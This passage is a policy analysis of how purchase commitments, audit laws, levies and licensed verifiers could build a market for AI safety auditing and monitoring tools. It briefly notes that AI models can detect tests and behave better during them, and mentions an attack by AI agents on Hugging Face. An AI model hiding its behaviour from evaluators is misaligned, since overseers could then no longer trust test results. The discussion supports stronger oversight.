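This could influence the specification in ways that are hard to detect. Suppose one design for a monitoring tool catches 90% of dangerous behaviour and raises 50 false alarms a year, while another catches 60% and raises five. If each false alarm costs a developer $100,000 in delays, the more sensitive tool's false alarms cost it $4.5 million more a year. The developer could reasonably argue for the less sensitive tool. Outsiders who would suffer from a missed danger might choose differently, and they couldn't easily tell whether the developer was worried about delays or about being caught.

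The market test from the second section, in which developers pay 20% of a tool's price, has the same weakness. If developers refuse to buy a product for their own use under a vaccine-style subsidy, the product is probably poor, but they may refuse a very good tool because it exposes them to scrutiny. The fund could ask auditors to pay the 20% instead, if those auditors don't depend on the developers for work.

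The conflict is smaller if donors or governments provide most of the money and appoint the judge. Developers could still comment on whether a tool is practical, but the judge should keep the test cases secret from both developers and suppliers.

### Making auditors less dependent on their clients

Under the Illinois independence rules, a developer can still replace an auditor it dislikes. Assigning auditors at random would remove that power. If an EU authority had chosen X's auditor, X couldn't have replaced FTI.

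Frontier AI has far fewer qualified auditors than Gujarat had, and each would need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated cases like this. A three-year assignment would also help toolmakers, because an auditor sure of keeping the client can justify buying software rather than improvising. But three years also gives the auditor time to become friendly with the people it examines.

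**Central payment** would stop developers from bargaining fees down until auditors can't afford to test. Developers would pay into a pool, like the proposed AI Assessment Fund, and the pool would pay auditors a fixed price. That price has to cover real testing, as the 45,000 rupees did. Even then, an auditor could keep whatever it didn't spend, so the pool might pay for testing software separately and reclaim any money left over.

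**Repeat checks** are harder to copy in AI audits. A second inspector can measure the same chimney ten days later, but a developer may have updated its model by then, and experts still disagree about how to measure some dangers. A repeat check would require the developer to preserve the version the auditor tested, and the auditor to record its methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

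Random rechecks are also a weaker deterrent when there are few audits. If an auditor does two audits a year and a regulator rechecks 20% of audits at random, the auditor can expect a recheck once every two and a half years. Repeating a fifth of the tests in every audit would be a stronger deterrent.

A regulator could also plant a known fault and see whether the auditor reports it. For example, it might arrange for a developer to put ten falsified test records in the developer's own files. This would work even where nobody knows the true level of risk, because the regulator knows what it planted. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman that proposes contracts of this kind. Funders could test tools the same way, and pay a supplier yearly for as long as its tool kept finding new faults.

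**Liability** would make auditors pay for damage caused by a false report, but it can also make them say less. In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating, saying the Commission might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for leaving them out, and Albert thinks fear of liability is the unstated reason.

American rating agencies reacted even more strongly in July 2010, when Congress removed a rule that had protected them from liability for ratings quoted in official bond documents. They refused to let borrowers quote their ratings. Sales of some bonds stalled because regulations required the documents to include ratings, and the financial regulator waived that requirement almost at once.

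Liability is therefore likely to work better for narrow statements that a court can check. An auditor that falsely claims to have run a test should be liable for the consequences, but few firms would accept unlimited liability for failing to predict a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow established best practice. If that practice included independent testing, auditors would have a reason to buy good tools even when their clients would prefer them not to.

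## Do legal requirements fix weak standards in place?

A legal requirement can keep a weak standard in use for years if it names a particular test and the people who could change the test have little reason to. Economists call this lock-in. The argument that audit laws cause it has five steps:

1. Legislators need a test that companies can carry out when the law takes effect, so they choose from the tests that already exist, including poor ones.
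2. A company that passes the test is legally safe, or nearly so.
3. A stricter test costs more, gives no extra legal protection and may find faults that the company would have to disclose.
4. Toolmakers therefore build whatever runs the required test most cheaply.
5. When a better test appears, companies that have passed the old one and firms that sell it lobby against a change.

Suppose a law requires developers to try the same 1,000 hostile prompts on every chatbot. Developers soon train their chatbots to refuse all 1,000. A toolmaker then invents software that writes new prompts for each chatbot and finds many more faults. It costs $200,000 a year, compared with $5,000 for running the old list, and few developers buy it because running the list is enough to comply with the law.

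How much harm the law has done depends on what developers would have bought without it. If they would have paid for the better software, the law has made chatbots less safe and taken away the toolmaker's market. If they would have bought nothing, the old list is still an improvement and the toolmaker has lost no sales.

### How a European standard gets its legal force

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose but doesn't set a number. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the ones for high-risk AI.

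In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that it assesses each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a provider that follows the cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"), but they can still act if they find that a system breaks the law. A provider can instead use its own method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

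The EU creates this incentive on purpose. One aim of the presumption, according to the preamble to the EU's general framework for product law, is to encourage companies to use harmonised standards. The second and third steps of the lock-in argument therefore describe European policy quite well.

The first step fits less well, because the Commission can reject a standard that already exists. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, because the standard and the AI Act differ on what "risk" means and on what the management system is for. CEN and CENELEC had to write a new standard. The Commission also sent back a draft on cybersecurity. These decisions kept weak standards out of the law, but they probably caused some of the delay that led the EU to postpone its rules.

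The Commission's criteria could still favour familiar tests. Under its checklist, tests should be reproducible and leave no room for arbitrary choices. Engineers can repeat a test of how often face recognition software confuses two people, but it is much harder to write a repeatable test of whether a tired supervisor would notice its mistakes, even though the AI Act also requires human oversight.

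### What the first AI standard requires

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, became applicable on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers the provider's quality management system. It changes little for most makers of testing tools, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything".

The public draft from October 2025, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has chapters on the provider's strategy for complying with the law, the responsibilities of managers, staff competence, documents, data management, testing, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after the sale and reports of serious incidents. An annex gives non-binding guidance on how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system might affect.

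A quality management standard requires a provider to organise its testing, but leaves it to other standards to specify how to measure accuracy, bias and resistance to attack. Two makers of hiring software could both have documented testing procedures even if one tests on 500 past applications and the other on 50,000. The standard is therefore likely to create demand for record-keeping software and consultants before it creates demand for better tests.

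A provider that follows EN 18286 also gets the presumption of conformity only for its quality management system, not for the AI system itself. A maker of face recognition software can't avoid hiring a notified body by following this standard alone, because that exception depends on standards for matters such as the system's accuracy, data and human oversight.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gives the stage each of these pending standards had reached in December 2025. The last column lists products that each standard might create demand for.

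| Subject of the standard | Stage in December 2025 | What a toolmaker might sell |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Drafters were working through more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions | Software for recording and tracking risks |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Public consultation expected in January 2026 | Logging and monitoring software |
| Accuracy and robustness | Public consultation expected in February 2026 | Testing software |
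| Cybersecurity | Drafters were rewriting it after the Commission's review | Simulated attacks |
| Quality of data sets | Early draft, with an appeal for more contributors | Software that finds gaps and errors in data |
| Bias | Early draft | Software that measures bias |

The standards on data and bias would probably help testing companies more than EN 18286 does. They were also among the furthest behind, which leaves toolmakers some time to influence them. A company with a good way to find errors in training data could offer its expertise to the drafters, who were asking for help.

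### Who writes the standards?

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that 55% of the 143 members it identified came from companies (54) or consultancies (24). The campaign group put academics at 16% of members and civil society at 9% in questions it sent to the European Commission (2025). Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, according to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025).

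The Commission disputes the claim that industry dominates. It cites a survey that the committee launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey and the campaign group's count may cover different people, since about 200 registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen that November. The survey's "independents" could also include some people the campaign group counted as consultants.

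Outsiders can't settle the question because the committee doesn't publish its members' affiliations. Even the Commission sees only which national standards body appointed each expert. A code of conduct forbids participants from revealing, without consent, who took part in a discussion or who they work for.

Counting committee seats also doesn't show who wrote which parts of the standards. An organisation that represents small businesses leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The Commission argues, reasonably, that the committee needs engineers who have built AI systems, and that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude them. But an engineer from a large developer has a reason to favour a test that their employer's products already pass.

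Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. In her decision of November 25, 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them. She still suggested ways to make the drafting more open, though her suggestions aren't binding. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised her request to the Commission two days later.

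The EU's highest court has ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards once they have legal effect. The Commission maintains that the ruling doesn't cover drafts and minutes, partly because publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards. This secrecy gives a company with an expert on the committee a commercial advantage, because it can start building software for a future test while its rivals wait for the public draft. For EN 18286, rivals had about a year between the public draft and the date the standard applied.

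### How the EU can revise a standard

A member state or the European Parliament can object to a cited standard that doesn't fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If CEN and CENELEC deliver an inadequate standard, the Commission can also write "common specifications" itself, although in February 2026 it wasn't planning to.

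These powers are better suited to a standard that was wrong from the start than to one that slowly becomes outdated. CEN and CENELEC normally review their standards at least every five years. A new version doesn't give the presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited it. A provider that adopts a better method early may therefore have to keep using the old one as well, or prove to regulators that the new one is good enough.

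The Commission asked for the first AI standards in May 2023 and cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal 41 months later. If a review began in 2031 and the revision took as long, the new version would arrive around the end of 2034. The revision should be quicker because the drafters would start from an existing text. But EN 18286 took a year just to get from public draft to citation, and a revised version would have to go through most of the same consultation, voting and assessment.

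The EU can at least replace a standard without amending the AI Act, but whether it does so in time will depend on who asks for the change. Providers that have built their procedures around EN 18286 will have to pay to adapt them to any revision, and most of the people a better standard would protect are not on the standards committee.

### New York's impact ratio

New York City's hiring law requires a much narrower test than the EU's AI Act. Its bias audits focus on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

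Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and a tool advances 80 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 30% ÷ 40%, or 0.75. American regulators use a rule of thumb from 1978 that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum.

The impact ratio doesn't measure how well the tool predicts job performance. An employer could replace the tool with a lottery that advanced 40% of applicants at random, and the ratio would be close to 1. A careful test of the skills the job requires might score 0.75, so an auditor who reported only the two ratios would make the lottery look better.

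For tools that score applicants, auditors must calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, then 16% of men and 4% of women get interviews. The ratio of interview rates is 0.25, but the audit would still report a ratio of 1.

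Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose a tool advances 40% of men and 36 of the 100 applicants known to be women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 24% (36 of 150) and the ratio would fall to 0.6.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the published audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of those applicants belonged to the group in question, which the researchers consider unlikely. When they instead assumed that those applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%, which is still high for a test meant to reveal discrimination.

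The law also lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit does not measure the tool's behavior, even if every calculation is correct.

The city's law provides some evidence that legal requirements lock in weak standards. The city adopted a measure that was already 45 years old when the law took effect. Nearly every audit reported results only for the race and sex categories that the law requires, not for age or disability. Employers may have paid for broader tests and kept the results private, but the law gave them little reason to test more broadly. Eticas.ai built its audit software around the required calculations.

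The evidence for resistance to revision is weaker. Gerchick and colleagues mention that firms often hired to carry out the test have proposed refining it. That makes commercial sense, because an auditor can charge more for a difficult analysis than for simple division. Suppliers will defend an old test if they have an expensive product built around it, but a supplier with a better product has good reason to criticize the test.

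The law also probably did not replace better audits. Few employers publish any audit, so the alternative to a weak audit was probably more often no audit than a better one. The greater risk is that other states copy the formula because it is available, and that employers who have passed an audit convince themselves that their tools are fair.

### The Clean Air Act demanded technology that wasn't ready

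Legislators can set a test that companies can't yet pass. In 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by the 1976 model year. No carmaker sold technology that could do this. Policy researchers call such a law "technology-forcing". The fine was up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits, more than most new cars cost.

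The carmakers asked for a one-year delay, which the law allowed under certain conditions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused in 1972, but a federal court told it to reconsider. In 1973 the EPA granted the delay and set interim limits, which were stricter in California than elsewhere. The limits were low enough to push most manufacturers towards catalytic converters, which turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into less harmful gases. Most new American cars had a converter by the 1975 model year.

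After further delays, Congress moved the full hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, five or six years after the law's original deadlines. It also weakened the limit for nitrogen oxides. The law still transformed the industry, and by 1981 most new cars used a more advanced converter that reduced all three pollutants.

Gerard and Lave (2005) emphasise in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* how much depended on whether carmakers believed the EPA would enforce the limits. The original penalty was almost too large to be believable, since no government was likely to shut down General Motors. Interim limits gave the EPA a demand it could realistically enforce.

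Several other conditions helped:

- **The law specified a result.** Engineers could measure grams of pollution per mile in a standard driving test, and manufacturers could use any method that passed. Honda met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no catalytic converter, which made it harder for American carmakers to insist that the limits were impossible.
- **The technology was close enough.** Researchers already knew that catalysts could clean exhaust gases. The difficulty was making a converter that was cheap and would last for 50,000 miles.
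- **Regulators removed an obstacle.** Lead in petrol ruins catalysts, so the EPA required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974.
- **The market was huge.** Americans bought around ten million new cars a year, so companies that made ceramics and catalysts could expect to recover their research costs.

Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Selling to five to ten developers offers a toolmaker much less reward than selling parts for ten million cars a year. Most AI dangers also have no measure equivalent to grams per mile, so a law that required developers to cut the risk of deception by 90% would lead to disputes about what to measure.

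A narrower target might work. For example, a law could require that, from 2031, developers use a system that detects at least 95% of the falsified training records an inspector plants. The inspector could count how many the system caught, and suppliers would have several years to improve their tools. Legislators would need good reason to think 95% was achievable, and an interim target in case it wasn't.

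Requiring a measurable result can also encourage cheating. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution only while the test was running. AI models can sometimes detect a test and may behave better during it, even if nobody designed them to. Inspectors would therefore need to keep changing the test, which would make it harder for a supplier to know exactly what to build.

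### Fixed and moving legal wording

Legislators can also refer to best practices, as the Illinois law does, instead of naming a method or a result. Best practices can improve without new legislation. If good auditors begin to run their own tests of dangerous abilities, an auditor that only reads documents might no longer meet expectations.

| What the law specifies | Example | Can a supplier tell in advance what will qualify? | Can a better method win sales? |
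|---|---|---|---|
| A method | New York City's impact ratio | Yes | Only after officials change the rules |
| A measured result | Clean Air Act limits on pollution per mile | Yes, if the test procedure is public | Yes, if it reaches the result more cheaply or reliably |
| Best practice | Illinois frontier AI law | Often not | Yes, once auditors or regulators accept it |

Legal wording whose meaning changes over time makes suppliers' income less certain. Suppose the monitoring tool that costs $8 million to develop would bring in $12 million, after installation costs, if auditors accepted it. If the law named the tool's method, the supplier could expect a profit of $4 million. If the law mentioned only best practice and the supplier saw a 50% chance of acceptance, expected income would be $6 million, which is less than the development cost, so the supplier wouldn't build the tool.

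A rival that invents a better method three years later would prefer a law that requires best practice, because it would then have a chance to sell its tool. If the law named the first supplier's method, the rival could sell very little until the law was amended. Naming a method therefore helps the first generation of tools more, while requiring best practice helps later generations more.

A best-practice standard can also become circular when there are only a few companies. If none of the largest developers uses a new tool, they can argue that it isn't an established practice and so they don't have to buy it. Courts don't always accept this reasoning. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios weren't yet standard equipment on tugs. But a supplier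 can't base its business plan on the possibility that a court will find the whole industry negligent.

Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of methods they accept, updating it every year, and allowing any other method that a company can show to be at least as good. Suppliers would then know which methods regulators accept before building tools for them, and new suppliers could still enter the market with a different method. This only works if the regulator has staff who can judge the evidence. Otherwise the list will become outdated like any other standard.

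### Can a purchase contract lock in a weak standard?

The specification in a purchase contract can become outdated as well. Suppose a group of funders signs a five-year contract in 2027 for software that detects 95% of falsified training records. By 2029, AI may be able to produce forgeries that the software misses. The supplier would still have met the contract's terms, so the funders would have to keep paying for a tool that no longer does what they wanted.

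A weak specification does less damage in the contract than it would in a law. The contract ends in 2032 without a vote, and the funders can write a better specification for the next one. Until then, the contract binds only the funders and the supplier. A developer outside the group can buy a better tool in 2029, and so can the funders if they are willing to pay for it as well as the contracted one.

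This protection weakens as the contract covers more buyers and more years. If every large developer joined the group and promised to buy for ten years, the same length as pneumococcal vaccine makers' supply commitments, a rival with a better tool would have almost no customers left. Funders can limit the problem with shorter contracts, or by paying each year only if the tool passes a new set of tests, but a supplier will want a higher price under either condition.

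## Can purchase commitments and legal requirements be combined?

There are at least four ways to combine purchase commitments with legal requirements. Funders can buy tools before a law requires audits, a compulsory levy can pay for an independent buyer, a government can license private verifiers that compete for developers' business, or a government can use its own purchasing power. Nobody has tried any of these at scale for AI safety tools, so the evidence comes mostly from other industries and from proposed laws.

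### Buying tools before the Illinois audits begin

A law can create demand on a fixed date, but somebody has to pay for the tools and train the auditors before then. Frontier wants a clear path to public or legally required demand before it signs a carbon removal deal. This rule is the closest existing example of a purchase commitment designed to lead into such demand.

The largest developers must start hiring auditors in Illinois on January 1, 2028, less than 13 months from early December 2026. That is too little time to invent a way to prove how a company trained a model. It is probably enough to adapt software that compares a developer's test records with the promises in its safety framework, and that runs on the developer's premises. A group of donors could promise $10 million for this and spend it as follows:

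| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | The donors publish a specification and put the money in an account they can't withdraw from. |
| September 2027 | A university laboratory hides 40 falsified records among 2,000. A tool passes if it finds at least 36 and raises no more than 20 false alarms. |
| October 2027 | The donors pay $2 million for each of the first three tools that pass. |
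| October to December 2027 | The donors spend the other $4 million on practice audits of two developers, each by two audit firms working separately. |

Suppose one of these tools costs $3 million to develop. If three rivals evenly split Illinois spending on tools, each receives $1.75 million a year under the earlier middle estimate. If half of that covers running costs and the law has a 70% chance of surviving, each supplier's expected margin is about $610,000 a year, and it needs almost five years to recover its development costs. With $2 million from the donors, it needs about 20 months.

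The practice audits would give the best evidence of readiness. If two firms examine the same developer and reach different conclusions about whether it kept its promises for a fifth of those promises, auditing isn't ready, even if every tool passed the laboratory's test. The donors should also check that the developers' security staff let the software run on real records. By December 2027 there should be about 42 trained auditors, enough for seven audits at the middle estimate. They should work at enough different firms that each developer can find a firm with no financial ties to it.

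The main weakness is that Illinois or Congress could cancel the audits after the donors have paid. The donors could protect suppliers by promising them another $500,000 per qualifying tool for every year the audits are delayed, which would cost up to $1.5 million a year. Nobody has yet offered to fund anything like this.

A legislature could also make the start date depend on supply. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year after the government licenses the first one "with capacity to accept an engagement".

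This is better than the situation in the EU, where assessors and legislators waited for each other. Under the bill, a firm that invests early can start the countdown to the audit requirement by getting a licence. But it might then wait a year for its first client, and a purchase commitment could give it work in the meantime. One small verifier could also start the countdown for every developer and then have no competitors and more work than it could do.

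### A compulsory levy with an independent buyer

Under a levy, the law sets how much companies pay and an independent body decides what to buy. Britain has used one for gambling since April 2025. Gambling companies previously donated to research, prevention and treatment under licence conditions that set no minimum amount, and some gave as little as £1. They now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, which is customers' stakes minus the winnings paid out. Online casinos and bookmakers pay the highest rate, so one with an annual yield of £500 million owes £5.5 million a year.

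The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The National Health Service commissions the treatment in England, and the public funding agency UKRI commissions the research. The companies can't choose the researchers or stop paying when they dislike a finding.

The AI proposals so far are weaker because they let companies stay out. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, much as the researchers in Gujarat did for factories. But the industry fee that would fund it is "opt-in", so a developer with something to hide could decline, leaving the others to pay more or accept fewer audits. The FRONTIER Act includes a compulsory fee, but only to fund a register of developers.

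If the AI Assessment Fund's rate of 0.05% of capital spending became compulsory, and seven companies paid an average of $30 million, the fund would collect $210 million a year, ten times the middle estimate for the Illinois audits. If a quarter were reserved for tools, as Britain reserves a fifth of its gambling levy for research, toolmakers would receive $52.5 million a year.

A pool could also pay for things that auditors now accept as gifts. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigator with its own budget could at least choose a different company's model.

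The weakness of a levy is that demand depends on a single buyer, the pool that the levy funds. The pool's managers might favour familiar suppliers or underpay for tools that companies have already built. The pool could avoid the underpayment, known as a hold-up problem, by using the levy's money to make purchase commitments before companies build the tools.

Choosing people whom everyone trusts to run the pool may be harder. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. The pool would face the same attacks if it hired those evaluators, but excluding them would mean losing some of the most experienced people in a small field.

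Switching to a levy can also hurt organisations that relied on voluntary money. GambleAware, the charity that distributed most of the gambling industry's donations, announced in 2025 that it would close because public bodies were taking over its work. An AI levy would need a transition period so that evaluators didn't lose their grants before levy money was available to hire them.

### Private verifiers that compete for business

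In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the results it wants and license private organisations to find ways of achieving them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these organisations but could choose which. An organisation that invented a cheaper or more reliable test could therefore win clients from its competitors.

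This could be good for toolmakers, because a verifier's methods are a large part of what it sells. An op-ed from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, compares verification to a crash test rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word (the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*). Crash tests need equipment, whereas an auditor can check many promises by reading documents.

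The government still has to set a measurable goal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. If nobody can measure the risk of deception well, licensed verifiers will compete to meet a goal that only looks precise.

### What happened to the verification bills

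In September 2026, California enacted SB 813, the best-known bill on independent verification organisations, but the law does not require companies to hire one. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the first version instead offered companies civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a state-approved private body had certified.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), offers much less legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Removing immunity weakened demand for audits, but it also removed the temptation to get certified only for protection from lawsuits. A certificate that blocked lawsuits would have been valuable even if it contained no information, as a top credit rating can be.

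The California law gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating verifiers. The Illinois audit requirement begins the same day, so a California designation will probably come too late to help developers choose their first auditors. Applicants must describe the benchmarks, technologies and methods they intend to use, and designated verifiers must report on their methods every year. Toolmakers could learn from these reports what verifiers use.

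A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia passed a law ordering a study of how to license verifiers, and its legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Neither AB 1405 nor the Virginia law requires anyone to buy an audit.

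California may go further. In November 2026 a state report recommended compulsory independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and use, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the report. But Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt the recommendation.

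The FRONTIER Act is the closest thing to a full regulatory market. Its verification duty applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, which is harder than judging whether it followed its own framework. At least every six months, they would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask them to soften the report before officials saw it.

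The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. It would also override new state requirements for audits of frontier AI, according to MLex (2026), so its passage could replace a supplier's state markets with a national one.

### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Developers could pick lenient verifiers just as they could pick lenient auditors, and the risk is greater than in financial auditing because there are so few clients. If five verifiers serve five developers, a verifier that offends its client can lose all its income.

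In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) use game theory to study how a government could reward good auditors when it can't tell them from bad ones. Auditors in the model first decide whether to invest in high-quality methods. AI companies see that decision and then choose whether to develop AI safely.

Paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch does not keep companies safe. Suppose thorough auditing costs $1 million more than superficial auditing, and the government pays $3 million per catch. A company that faces a thorough auditor behaves safely, so the auditor has nothing to catch and is $1 million worse off than a superficial one. Auditors stop investing in thorough audits, and companies go back to taking risks.

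Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor unless evidence emerges that it missed something. With the same numbers, a thorough auditor keeps $2 million after costs. A superficial auditor whose client is unsafe expects $3 million times the chance that nobody discovers its failure. If the chance of discovery is 20%, it expects $2.4 million, more than the thorough auditor keeps. At 50%, it expects $1.5 million, so thorough work pays better. The government therefore needs enough expertise of its own to discover failures at least a third of the time.

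The model's main results assume 50 AI companies. When Bova et al. reduced the number to about ten, the incentives had weaker effects, which is discouraging for a market of five to ten frontier developers.

The FRONTIER Act uses a similar principle. A verifier loses its licence if the models it approved turn out not to be adequately safe, unless it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer didn't carry out. It can also lose its licence if its methods become obsolete, so it has a reason to keep buying better tools. The government could order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

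How well this works depends on whether anyone notices a bad assessment before a disaster. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That should make them more willing to give firm opinions than the auditors of online platforms have been, but it leaves the threat of losing a licence as their main incentive to assess carefully. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

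### Governments as customers

A government can buy tools and evaluations itself, or refuse to buy AI that hasn't passed one. The British and American governments have mostly paid for their own testing staff and for research grants:

| Programme | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (founded in 2023 as a taskforce) | £100 million at the start | Mainly its own staff, research and testing |
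| The institute's Systemic Safety Grants (2024) | £8.5 million | Research grants, up to £200,000 each in the first round |
| The institute's Alignment Project (2025), with partners | £15 million at launch | Research grants of up to £1 million |
| UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | Development of new assurance tools |
| US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Its own evaluations and guidance |

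The British taskforce also brought in outside groups in 2023, including the security firm Trail of Bits and the team that became METR, to help with evaluations. But none of the sums in the table is a promise to buy a tool that meets a specification. A public institute can also compete with toolmakers. The British institute wrote its own evaluation software, Inspect, and has given it away since 2024. This helps small evaluators that can't afford a commercial product, but it leaves start-ups with less to sell.

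A government that wanted to buy evaluations of every frontier model would need legal powers to access them as well as money for the evaluations. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator and relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee access before a model's release. The committee lists the lack of legal powers to obtain access as one of ten gaps in British policy.

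The government might do better to run the tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, argues that this could be faster than building a market of private assessors, since there are only roughly five frontier laboratories. Under that framework, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline for testing it. CAISI would need enough staff and software to meet its deadlines, so it could become a large customer for toolmakers, though it might also be their only one.

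Governments can use their AI contracts to impose requirements on developers without an audit law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposes making federal contracts conditional on a completed evaluation and approval for release. The American government already does something similar with cloud computing through its FedRAMP programme. A provider that wants to sell to federal agencies generally has to pass a security assessment, usually by an accredited outside firm that the provider pays.

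The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each. If a contract that size required a $3 million audit, the audit would cost 1.5% of the contract's maximum value, so a developer that wanted the contract would pay for it. But a developer that didn't want government work could ignore the requirement, and an agency in a hurry to use a new model might waive it. California has also tried to influence AI companies through its purchases. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites a March 2026 order on protecting civil rights and privacy when the state buys AI.

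### Does an expected law stop companies from buying early?

A developer that expects an audit law may wait to see what the law requires before buying safety tools. Suppose a record-checking system costs $2 million and would prevent $500,000 of problems in 2027. If there is a 40% chance that auditors in 2028 will insist on a different system, the expected waste from buying now is $800,000, which is more than the $500,000 benefit, so the developer waits. If the chance were 10%, the expected waste would be $200,000 and the developer would buy.

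Developers have good reason to be unsure now, because Illinois hasn't defined the auditing standards it refers to, California may add its own requirements, and Congress could override both. In September 2026, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, a developer may learn a good deal by waiting a year.

Legislators can reduce this problem by promising to accept work that companies have already done. Under SB 813, California's agency must accept, where practicable, audits carried out for similar requirements elsewhere. Illinois could promise that any tool passing a published blind test before 2028 will count as acceptable evidence for the first two years of audits.

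An expected law can also lead companies to act before it requires them to. Anthropic and OpenAI opened their offices to outside evaluators a few months after Illinois passed its audit law, perhaps partly to prepare for it. But several serious incidents with AI agents had also put them under pressure, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed. A company might also buy early to persuade legislators that no law is needed. In that case, its voluntary purchases could shrink once a law no longer seems likely.

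### Early buyers can shape the rule

The companies that buy the first tools will know the most about them, so legislators and auditors will ask for their advice. Suppose developers fund the $10 million commitment and insist that a qualifying tool check only the records they choose to supply. Three products are built that way, auditors learn to use them, and by 2028 checking only those records has become the "best practice" that the Illinois law refers to. The developers would then have in effect written the legal requirement without breaking any rule or having to persuade legislators.

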